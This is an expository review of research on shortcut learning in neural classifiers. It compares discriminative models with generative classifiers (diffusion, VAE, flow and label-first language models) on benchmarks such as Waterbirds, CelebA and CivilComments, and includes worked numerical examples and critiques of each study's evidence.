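Average accuracy improved with model size in all three cases. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the shortcut from the simulated data, or made the majority and minority groups equally large, larger models also did better on the worst group. This supports their explanation, because larger models did worse on that group only when there was a strong shortcut.

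The max-margin argument also implies that giving minority examples more weight won't help a large model, because every training example has to reach a margin of 1 whatever its weight in the loss. Removing majority examples does change the solution, because a model that relies on the core feature then has fewer of them to memorize. On CelebA, a large model trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group. Its average accuracy was about the same as that of a small model trained on all the data with reweighting.

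### When the core feature is perfect

With a noisy core feature, even the best classifier for the training distribution uses the shortcut. Reliance on the shortcut is more surprising when the core feature is fully sufficient, as it should be in *Waterbirds*. Nagarajan and colleagues studied such easy tasks, and began with a case in which the max-margin explanation fails. Suppose the core feature equals the label exactly, the shortcut is +B or −B, and there is no noise. The core weight must then be at least 1 for both groups to reach a margin of 1, and adding weight to the shortcut only lowers the minority's margin. The max-margin solution therefore gives the shortcut no weight, however strongly the shortcut correlates with the label.

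Nagarajan and colleagues found that on real data (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs), unlike in this example, a linear classifier needs larger weights to fit more training examples. This is probably because larger sets include harder examples. Fitting only the minority through the core features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting all the examples that way. The solution with the smallest weights uses the shortcut for the majority and small additional weights on the core features for the minority. The researchers call this a geometric skew.

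When B = 1, their theorem bounds the shortcut's weight in terms of r, the size of the weights needed for the minority alone divided by the size needed for all the data, with the shortcut excluded in both cases. The shortcut's weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, and a weight of 0.8 turns a margin of 1 into −0.6 when the shortcut flips. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

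Nagarajan and colleagues also found that training can produce a classifier that relies on the shortcut even when the max-margin solution does not. In the first steps, all examples contribute about equally to the gradient, so the shortcut's weight grows faster the more the majority share exceeds the minority share. Later steps reduce its relative weight, but by then the gradients are so small that this takes extremely long. The researchers call this effect a statistical skew. To isolate it, they took a balanced dataset and duplicated the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies don't change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the resulting dataset relied more on the shortcut, with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

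Other experiments tested ordinary networks on modified photographs. When a colored line in CIFAR-10 images correlated with the class only in training, a ResNet's accuracy on shifted data fell by 10% or more. In a task of telling cats from dogs, most training images had a blue tint and a few had a green tint, but tint did not correlate with animal. Accuracy still fell by 20% or more when all test images had the green tint. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two color channels. They conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure, even in easy tasks.

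Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, returned to the Gaussian test case with σ = 0, so that the core feature is the label itself. They used 1,000 training examples, 300 features, B = 10 and a noise variance of 1. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Logistic regression fitted all the training data, but its test accuracy was below 40%, and still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training set. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it disagreed.

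This model had fewer weights than training examples, so shortcut reliance doesn't require more weights than examples. Puli and colleagues proved that in this situation the max-margin solution can depend more on the shortcut than on the core feature, if the minority is small and both B and the number of noise features are large enough. The rough estimate above doesn't apply here, because 1,000 noise vectors can't be nearly perpendicular with only 298 noise features. It would slightly favor the core feature, at 1 against about 1.4.

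Puli and colleagues object to the theory of gradient starvation on similar grounds. Pezeshki and colleagues assume that each feature belongs almost entirely to a single example, which is false in the Gaussian test case, yet spectral decoupling still works there. Puli and colleagues attribute its success to its effect on margins. A model that relies on the shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than minority ones, and the spectral decoupling penalty discourages such differences. With fewer features than examples, a linear classifier that gives every training example exactly the same margin must use only the core feature.

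They therefore tested four losses that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling. They chose the settings using group labels on validation data for the first two columns of results, and using only class labels for the last two.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | The four losses | Ordinary training, no group labels | The four losses, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Waterbirds* | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
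| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic or non-toxic online comments) | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over two runs. The improvement is consistent, but the CelebA baseline differs between studies. Ordinary training reached 72.8% here and only 40.4% in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment. Puli and colleagues found that the learning rate and the penalty on large weights alone could change the result by more than 20 points, and suggest that high values of both keep margins from growing. A discriminative classifier's reliance on shortcuts therefore depends heavily on how carefully it is tuned.

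### Predictive features and available features

B stands for something hard to measure in a photograph. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Availability depends, for instance, on how many pixels the feature covers.

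They generated data with two Gaussian features, a shortcut and a core feature that was right 90% of the time. They then compared how much networks relied on each feature with how much LDA, the best possible classifier for such data, would. When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. The more layers a network had, the more its reliance on the shortcut exceeded LDA's. In images of a colored circle and a colored square, a ResNet-18 also favored a larger but less predictive shape.

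Linear networks showed almost no such bias. The max-margin results don't apply here because no linear boundary separates the training examples. The classes overlap, and there are no noise features with which to memorize the exceptions. Logistic regression then has a single best fit, and making a feature ten times larger makes its weight ten times smaller, so the predictions stay the same.

Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and distance of the class means from zero. To outweigh a core feature that is right 90% of the time, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time would need only about 24% more amplification. The derivation assumes very little spread within each class, so this figure is only a rough guide.

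They also trained ResNet-18 models on versions of *Waterbirds* in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its color improved accuracy on these birds.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In later work, predictivity and availability are less clearly separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability using the mathematics of very wide networks and found that a shortcut's availability increased with its correlation with the label. This measure can miss a shortcut that a network learns after another one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a common formal definition of a shortcut feature, and bases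 its own definition on a comparison between features.

Shortcuts also seem to be spread throughout a network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data and found that all layers contributed. Shallow layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while deep layers mostly lost information about the core feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) provide the strongest theoretical support for a form of gradient starvation in nonlinear networks, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, the label depends on whether two features have the same sign or different signs, so neither is informative alone. A third feature is a simple shortcut. They proved that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. The large margins of majority examples then slow further learning,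 and accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

Their full proof requires the minority's share to shrink toward zero as the number of features grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule but doesn't forget the shortcut.

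A shortcut that fits the majority quickly may sometimes help a model learn the real rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), models had to predict whether the sum of a sequence of whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Models were substantially more likely to learn the real rule when the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time rather than 50%, but only if they had enough capacity. The proposed explanation, like gradient starvation, starts from the observation that majority examples stop contributing to the gradient once the shortcut fits them. The minority examples then dominate the gradient and push the model away from the shortcut. This is still a hypothesis about one artificial task. In the Gaussian example with 32 training points, by contrast, the minority examples mostly affected the weights on the noise features, because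 memorizing three examples was much easier than learning the core feature.

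## The first deep generative classifiers, 2018 to 2024

A generative classifier has to model the whole input, so researchers hoped deep generative models would rely less on shortcuts. They tried the idea on handwritten digits in 2018. By 2023, image generators could classify photographs about as accurately as some standard discriminative networks, although they needed far more computation per photograph.

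### Scoring a photograph with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. During training, a program adds random noise to a photograph, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy photograph and a label or caption. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, used such models as classifiers without further training. Their methods assume that the network predicts the noise better when it has the correct label. For a photograph that shows either a waterbird or a landbird, the procedure is:

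1. Draw a noise level and a random noise value for every pixel, then mix them into the photograph. With weights of 0.8 for the photograph and 0.6 for the noise, a pixel of 0.5 with a noise value of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2.
2. Run the network on the noisy photograph with the label "waterbird". If it predicts −0.9 for that pixel, the squared error is 0.01. Add up the errors over all pixels.
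3. Run it again on the same noisy photograph with the label "landbird".
4. Repeat with new draws, average the errors for each label and choose the label with the lower average.

The table shows invented totals for four draws.

| Draw | Error with "waterbird" | Error with "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 812 | 815 |
| 2 | 768 | 772 |
| 3 | 840 | 841 |
| 4 | 792 | 796 |
| Average | 803 | 806 |

"Waterbird" wins by 3, although the totals vary by more than 70 from draw to draw. This is why using the same noise for both labels is important. If "waterbird" were scored only on draws 1 and 3 and "landbird" only on draws 2 and 4, the averages would be 826 and 784, and the wrong label would win. Clark and Jaini found that sharing the noise made their method roughly 100 times as efficient on CIFAR-100.

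These classifiers use the average error in place of log p(x|y), which a diffusion model can't compute exactly. One weighting of the error gives a lower bound on log p(x|y), but both papers chose weights that classified better. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues reached 79.1% accuracy by weighting all noise levels equally, compared with 74.0% using the bound's weights. The classifiers therefore apply Bayes' rule only approximately, and they also assume that all classes are equally common.

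### Scoring a text with the label first or last

A language model that reads the label first, like the one Kasa and colleagues tested, can compute p(x|y) exactly. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, supplied the label by replacing the usual start-of-text token with a token for the class. The score for each label is the sum of the log-probabilities of the words. Suppose a film review consists of the words "dull film":

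| Label placed first | Probability of "dull" | Probability of "film" after "dull" | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.02 | 0.30 | −5.12 |
| Positive | 0.002 | 0.33 | −7.32 |

The text is about nine times as probable under "negative". If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "negative" a probability of about 90%.

The pseudo-generative variant puts the label last, so it takes "dull film" as input and predicts the label as the next token. If it had learned the joint distribution perfectly, it would also give 90%, because p(y)p(x|y) and p(x)p(y|x) are equal. Trained models can differ, however. With the label last, one term of the loss is the ordinary discriminative loss for the label given the text, which flattens once a shortcut predicts the label. A model trained with the label first learns about the label only through its effect on the words.

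The variants also differ greatly in cost. The table counts forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one input.

| Classifier | Passes with 2 classes | Passes with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 1 | 1 |
| Language model, label last | 1 | 1 |
| Language model, label first | 2 | 1,000 |
| Diffusion model, 250 draws per class | 500 | 250,000 |

Diffusion classifiers need less computation if they drop unlikely classes early. For photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested every breed 25 times and then only the best five another 225 times. This took about 2,000 passes per photograph instead of 9,250, and 18 seconds on one graphics card. An ImageNet photograph still took about 1,000 seconds. When a fast discriminative model first narrowed the choice to 20 classes, the time fell to 150 seconds and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.6%.

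### One model for each digit

The early work was mostly about adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues trained ten variational autoencoders (VAEs), one for each handwritten digit. A VAE learns to describe an image with a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. To classify a new image, their method tries 8,000 random sets of these numbers in each VAE, improves the best set in 50 steps, and picks the digit whose VAE gives the image the highest approximate likelihood.

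They attacked this classifier and several others in many ways and recorded the median size of the smallest perturbation that caused a misclassification. A larger median means a more robust classifier. All four classifiers in the table got about 99% of unperturbed digits right.

| Measure of the perturbation | Ordinary network | Network trained on perturbed digits | VAEs | VAEs, pixels rounded to black or white |
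|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Number of pixels changed | 9 | 4 | 22 | 36 |

The network trained on perturbed digits was robust mainly to limited changes in each pixel, the kind used in its training. The VAEs had no such training but were more robust than the ordinary network on all three measures. Their scores depend mostly on the squared distance between an image and its reconstruction, which changes gradually as the image changes. Many of the perturbations that fooled them made the digit look partly like another digit.

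Schott and colleagues acknowledged that their search procedure blocks attacks that rely on exact gradients, which may have made the VAEs look more robust than they were. They designed an attack specifically for their model to reduce this problem. A more serious limitation is that a preliminary version of the model reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. Robustness to small perturbations also differs from robustness to distribution shift, and Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that the first doesn't lead to the second.

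### Why the likelihood can neglect the class

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) explained why success on digits might not carry over to photographs. They used a flow model, which turns an image into Gaussian variables through reversible steps and so gives an exact p(x|y). When they trained it only to maximize likelihood, it classified 96.9% of digits correctly but 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

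Likelihood can be measured as the number of bits needed to store an image, with fewer bits meaning higher likelihood. The model needed 3.47 bits for each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 10,700 bits in total. Knowing which of the ten classes the photograph belongs to can save at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, about 0.03% of the total, so a model that ignores the class does almost as well on this measure. When Fetaya and colleagues added a separate classification loss, accuracy rose to 83.2%, but likelihood got worse. The model then needed 3.54 bits per value, which adds about 215 bits per photograph, or 65 times the most that the label can save.

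They traced the difference between digits and photographs to the amount of variation unrelated to the class. To test this, they replaced the digits' black backgrounds with grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The added classification loss kept accuracy at 98%, but the model gave blends of two digits about as high a likelihood as real images. With plain digits, the likelihood dropped sharply for such blends, so the photographic backgrounds made unnatural images harder to detect.

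Backgrounds can also change the predicted class. If the background is unrelated to the class, a perfect model gives it the same probability under both labels, so it cancels out, but a learned model makes errors. Suppose the bird favors "waterbird" by 10 bits, and the model overestimates the probability of 3,000 background values under "landbird" by 0.01 bits each. The background then adds 30 bits in favor of "landbird", so the model predicts "landbird". Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but errors on the same stretch of bamboo are probably often in the same direction.

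A generative classifier can also overcount the evidence from a background that is correlated with the label. In *Waterbirds*, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs, so water provides log₂(0.95/0.05), or 4.2 bits, of evidence for "waterbird", however many pixels show it. A model that treats the left and right halves of the water as independent evidence would count 8.5 bits. The same double counting distorted naive Bayes's predictions in the spam example, and a poor generative model can repeat it many times when a shortcut covers much of the image.

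A better model would reduce these errors but would not guarantee robustness to adversarial perturbations. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case in which a generative model is arbitrarily close to the true distribution, yet tiny perturbations can make it misclassify about half of all inputs without lowering their likelihood under the model.

### Chroma-VAE: when the generative model learns the shortcut

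Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, tested directly whether generative models avoid shortcuts. For the CelebA hair-color task, they pasted a small blue patch onto 90% of the training images of blond people. They then tested the classifiers with the patch only on images of blond people, with no patches, and with the patch only on images of everyone else.

| Classifier | Patch on blond hair | No patches | Patch on other hair |
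|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Class-conditional generative | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
| Chroma-VAE | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |

The generative classifier relied on the patch about as heavily as the discriminative one. This is expected, because the patch appeared only with blond hair in training, so even a perfect model of the training data would classify anyone with a patch as blond. The experiment shows that modeling the whole input is not enough to avoid shortcuts, but it is weaker evidence about shortcuts that are sometimes wrong in training.

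The remedy, Chroma-VAE, exploits the fact that a shortcut can often be described in a few numbers. It splits a VAE's description of each image into two parts. Both parts help reconstruct the image, but only the first feeds a classifier in the initial training. The shortcut mostly ends up in the first part because it is the most compact information that predicts the label. Yang and colleagues then discard that classifier and train a new one on the second part alone.

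On Colored MNIST, where color is misleading in the test set, this raised accuracy from 17.8% for an ordinary classifier to 72.4%. Deliberately wrong labels limit any classifier based on digit shape to 75%. In pneumonia detection from chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%, probably because the VAE did not capture enough of the medically relevant detail.

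Yang and colleagues note that Chroma-VAE may not suit complicated shortcuts such as the backgrounds in *Waterbirds*, which take a lot of information to describe. It also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a simple core feature, so it would tend to remove the core feature if that were the most compact predictor of the label.

### ImageNet and its shifted versions

The diffusion classifiers of 2023 could classify ordinary photographs. Clark and Jaini compared Google's Imagen and the open model Stable Diffusion, both trained on captioned images, with CLIP. On CIFAR-100, Imagen reached 84.3% accuracy, CLIP 68.6% and Stable Diffusion 45.3%. On ImageNet, Imagen reached 62.7% and CLIP 75.1%, although CLIP's lead almost disappeared when it received images at Imagen's lower resolution. The models differed in size, training data and text encoder, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of generative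 training.

In a more controlled comparison, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled photographs with discriminative networks trained on the same set. They tested them all on three shifted datasets. ImageNetV2 is a newer collection of similar photographs, ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

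| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 80.4% | 67.5% | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 81.2% | 69.6% | 20.8% | 39.9% |
| Diffusion classifier | 79.1% | 66.7% | 30.2% | 33.9% |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier did better than every discriminative network in the comparison, including those with higher ImageNet accuracy. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that its accuracy was 15 to 25 percentage points higher than its ImageNet score would predict, a difference called effective robustness. They knew of no earlier method that had substantially improved effective robustness without extra training data.

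The choice of test photographs might explain this result, although extra data can't. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a discriminative network misclassified, and a generative model may make different mistakes, as Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues point out. The diffusion classifier showed no such gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and it did worse than ResNet-101 on ObjectNet. Scoring with absolute instead of squared errors also lowered its accuracy from 30.2% to 13.2% on ImageNet-A, but only from 79.1% to 75.6% on ImageNet.

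### Shape, texture and training noise

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared image generators with 52 discriminative models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. One set shows objects with the wrong texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among answers that match either the shape or the texture. The accuracy column gives overall accuracy on the altered images.

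| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 71% |
| Vision transformer with 22 billion parameters | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, with diffusion-style noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

People averaged 96% on shape bias, and the generators were much closer to that than most discriminative models were, but they weren't consistently more accurate on altered images. The largest vision transformer, trained on four billion images, was the most accurate model in the table.

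The last row suggests that training on noisy images is one cause of the shape bias. Noise hides fine texture more than overall shape, so a network that learns from noisy images has to rely more on shape. When Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary discriminative ResNet-50 on such images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. Its accuracy on altered images fell, however, so a higher shape bias doesn't necessarily make a classifier more robust.

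Noise can't be the whole explanation, since Parti isn't a diffusion model. It predicts an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts text, and still had a shape bias of 92%. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the language encoders and the quantity and quality of the training data may also have contributed. Li and colleagues suggest that the 2023 results on shape and corrupted images may come from pre-training on extra data or from diffusion training itself. They trained all the models from scratch for their 2025 tests on shortcut benchmarks.

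### How later work has used these findings

The computation that diffusion classifiers require remains a major objection to them. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, credit them with humanlike errors and robustness to both shortcuts and adversarial perturbations, but consider them impractical for many uses because the computation grows with the number of classes. Their method uses a diffusion model only during training, to guide the internal features of an ordinary classifier that also learns from perturbed images. This improved both ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the finished classifier takes no more computation to run than before.

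Huang and colleagues also found that the features inside a diffusion model were less sensitive to fine detail than those of an ordinary classifier. They think this is probably because the model was trained on noisy images. The finding fits Jaini and colleagues' explanation of shape bias. A simple classifier built on the diffusion model's features withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, but it still needed training on perturbed images to compete with the most robust classifiers.

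## 2025: generative classifiers tested on five distribution-shift benchmarks

The diffusion classifiers of 2023 were either trained on large collections of captioned images or tested only on shifted versions of ImageNet, so it was unclear whether generative training by itself makes a classifier rely less on shortcuts. Li and colleagues tested this on five standard benchmarks in a 2025 ICLR paper. On all five, their generative classifiers were more accurate on the shifted data than any discriminative method in the comparison, by 0.5 to 46.5 percentage points. This lead doesn't seem to have the same cause on every benchmark.

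### The five datasets

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Accuracy reported on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Waterbirds* | Waterbird or landbird | How often the background matches the bird | Worst group |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | How often gender matches hair color | Worst group |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor or no tumor in images of tissue | The hospital | All test images |
| FMoW | Use of the land or building in a satellite image | The period, and the mix of world regions | Worst region in the new period |
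| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic online comment | How often a mentioned identity matches the label | Worst group |

In CelebA, blond men are so rare that a model can do well by treating all men as not blond. CivilComments is the only text dataset. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that it has 269,000 training comments, annotated for eight identities such as female, Muslim or Black. Pairing each identity with each of the two labels, toxic and non-toxic, gives 16 groups. If comments that mention a certain identity are toxic unusually often, a model can use the mention as a shortcut.

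The shortcuts in Camelyon17 are harder to identify. Li and colleagues point to traces of how each hospital stains its slides and collects its samples, which may help a classifier at the three training hospitals but mislead it at the fourth. Nobody has labeled these traces, so there are no majority and minority groups to compare.

### Training without knowledge of the shortcut

For the image datasets, the generative classifier was a diffusion model with 395 million parameters, which scored each image with the noise-prediction procedure described earlier. For CivilComments, it was a language model with 42 million parameters that received the label before the text. The discriminative classifiers were ResNets of three sizes for images and a transformer encoder with 67 million parameters for text. All the models started from random weights, so differences in pre-training data couldn't explain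 the results.

Besides ordinary training, Li and colleagues tried three discriminative methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts:

- Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased, and uses it to find the examples that a second network should concentrate on.
- Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network for a few epochs (passes through the data), picks out the examples it still gets badly wrong, and trains a second network that sees those examples more often.
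- Class balancing draws equally many examples from each class. This can help if the shortcut is related to the imbalance, as in CelebA, where the rare group belongs to the rare class.

Li and colleagues used no information about the shortcut in training or in choosing settings. They chose settings and stopping points by class-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class, using validation data from the same distribution as the training data. If 90% of comments are harmless, a filter that passes everything has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a class-balanced accuracy of only 50%. Many papers instead choose settings by worst-group accuracy, which assumes that the groups that will matter are already known.

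The discriminative models were tuned more thoroughly than the generative ones. For images, the search covered 48 combinations of three network sizes, four learning rates and four strengths of the penalty on large weights. The diffusion models used the default settings for image generation.

### Accuracy before and after the shift

Each table cell gives ID accuracy first and accuracy on the shifted data second. The best alternative is whichever of the three special methods did best on the shifted data.

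| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best alternative | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Waterbirds* | 88.8% / 32.2% | 88.1% / 32.9% (Just Train Twice) | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 94.1% / 68.9% (class balancing) | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 95.2% / 78.3% (class balancing) | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 52.1% / 31.8% (Just Train Twice) | 62.8% / 35.8% |
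| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 90.1% / 58.1% (class balancing) | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifiers' improvements on *Waterbirds* and Camelyon17 are large. The special methods barely helped on *Waterbirds*, and on Camelyon17 both Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice did about 12 points worse than ordinary training. But on CelebA, class balancing alone brought a discriminative model within half a point of the generative one, and the discriminative model had higher ID accuracy. Li and colleagues give a single figure for each method, with no spread across repeated runs, so a half-point difference is best read as a tie.

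On CivilComments, the generative model's accuracy was 8.1 points higher than ordinary training's on the worst group but 10.8 points lower on average, or about 108 more mistakes per thousand comments. Part of this trade-off may come from the model's decision rule, which picks the label that makes the text most probable without accounting for how rare toxic comments are.

### Effective robustness on some datasets, better learning on others

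A higher score on shifted data can simply mean that a model has learned the task better. Among models of the same kind, OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy, often roughly along a line. Suppose discriminative models with 90% ID accuracy get 50% of the worst group right, and those with 94% get 58% right. The line through these points predicts 54% for a model with 92% ID accuracy. If a new model with that ID accuracy gets 64%, its effective robustness is 10 points, the amount by which it exceeds the prediction. A model with 97% ID accuracy that gets 64% has no effective robustness, because the line predicts that score.

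Li and colleagues plotted ID against OOD accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers were better on both measures and fell on the same line as the discriminative ones. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers had the same or lower ID accuracy, but higher worst-group accuracy than discriminative models with similar ID accuracy. Camelyon17 may show the same pattern as CelebA and CivilComments, but its results were too noisy to be sure. Under Li and colleagues' interpretation, the gain on Waterbirds, the largest in the comparison, is therefore not an example of effective robustness.

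That reading depends on which discriminative models define the line. A ResNet trained from random weights learns poorly from a dataset as small as *Waterbirds*. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 that had about the same average accuracy as the generative model but only 60.0% accuracy on the worst group. If the two averages are comparable, the generative model would lie well above a line through pre-trained networks.

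In the plots, each discriminative point is a separate training run, while the diffusion points are successive checkpoints of a single run. The diffusion points therefore show how one model developed during training, but not how much the trend would vary between runs.

### Does the learning signal last longer?

Li and colleagues expected gradient starvation to affect the discriminative model but not the generative one, which still has to predict the rest of the input after learning the shortcut.

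They checked this on CivilComments by measuring the gradient norm, which reflects how strongly a single example affects the weight update. They averaged it over majority examples and over a minority group, toxic comments about Black people, then divided both averages by the majority average at epoch 5 to make the two models comparable. In the discriminative model, the majority gradient quickly fell to almost zero, while the minority gradient started high and then decayed too. In the generative model, the two groups had very similar gradients throughout, and both grew slightly during training.

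Gradient starvation predicts the result for the discriminative classifiers. The result for the generative classifiers is less informative because, as Li and colleagues note, a single text can always be made more probable, so the gradient never vanishes. That gradient could come from spelling, punctuation or common phrases as easily as from whatever makes a comment toxic. The explanation probably requires a lasting gradient, but finding one doesn't show that the model is learning core features.

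### Does learning to predict the text help by itself?

Generative pre-training often gives a network useful features, so the generative classifiers' advantage might come mostly from learning to predict text rather than from how they classify. To test this, Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on CivilComments with three objectives. One objective puts the label at the end of the text instead of the start, so the model learns p(x) and p(y|x) instead of p(x|y). This adds text prediction to an otherwise discriminative model.

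| What the model learns | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x), the label given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x), the text and then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y), the text given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding text prediction changed nothing, so Li and colleagues rejected the hypothesis. This fits the gradient starvation account, because a model trained with the label after the text still learns the label through the ordinary discriminative loss.

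This is also the best-controlled comparison in the paper, because all three rows use the same architecture and parameter count. The generative lead is 25.7 points here, compared with 8.1 in the main results. It is larger only because the discriminative model here reached 35.7% on the worst group, while the encoder in the main results reached 53.3%. The choice of discriminative architecture and its tuning therefore changed worst-group accuracy by 17.6 points, about twice the generative model's 8.1-point lead over the encoder.

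### Is it the size of the model?

The diffusion model had about 15 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, which has 26 million, so Li and colleagues tested larger ResNets to see whether size explained the results. The larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped. On CivilComments, the generative model was smaller than the discriminative one. Li and colleagues conclude that size does not explain the results.

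That is convincing for text. For images, it shows that making a ResNet bigger doesn't help, but even the largest ResNet was far smaller than the diffusion model and had a different architecture. Kasa and colleagues complained in 2026 that most earlier studies didn't compare models with equal capacity and training budgets, and the image results are open to that objection.

Larger generative models did better both before and after the shift on FMoW and CivilComments. But on Camelyon17, a small diffusion model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. Li and colleagues attribute the larger model's worse result to overfitting on limited data.

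### The pre-trained image encoder

One part of the image classifier, the encoder, was pre-trained on other photographs, whereas the ResNets had no pre-trained parts. The encoder compresses the 196,608 color values of a 256 × 256 image to 4,096 numbers, and the diffusion model works on those numbers.

Li and colleagues replaced this encoder with principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method that finds the few weighted sums of the data that preserve the most variation. They cut each image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and reduced each patch's 192 color values to four sums. They fitted the PCA separately to each dataset so that the encoding used no information from images outside that dataset.

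With PCA in place of the pre-trained encoder, accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, and results on CelebA also improved. On *Waterbirds*, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. Li and colleagues infer that pre-training has no consistent effect, which is right for the three datasets together. But on *Waterbirds*, 17.7 of the 47.2 points gained over ordinary training depended on the pre-trained encoder, though the remaining 29.5 points are still a big improvement.

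Li and colleagues also made the reverse comparison, giving the discriminative side the advantage of pre-training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet on the CelebA dataset. This improved its results, but its worst-group accuracy was still lower than the generative classifier's at similar ID accuracy. They describe the comparison as preliminary, and it covers one dataset.

### Looking at what the model generates

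The images a generative classifier produces give some indication of what it has learned. Li and colleagues generated CelebA faces from the same starting noise at successive points in training. A blond man became more probable in later versions of the model, which suggests that it had come to link hair color less closely with gender. The published example follows only one starting noise, so it serves better as an illustration of the method than as proof.

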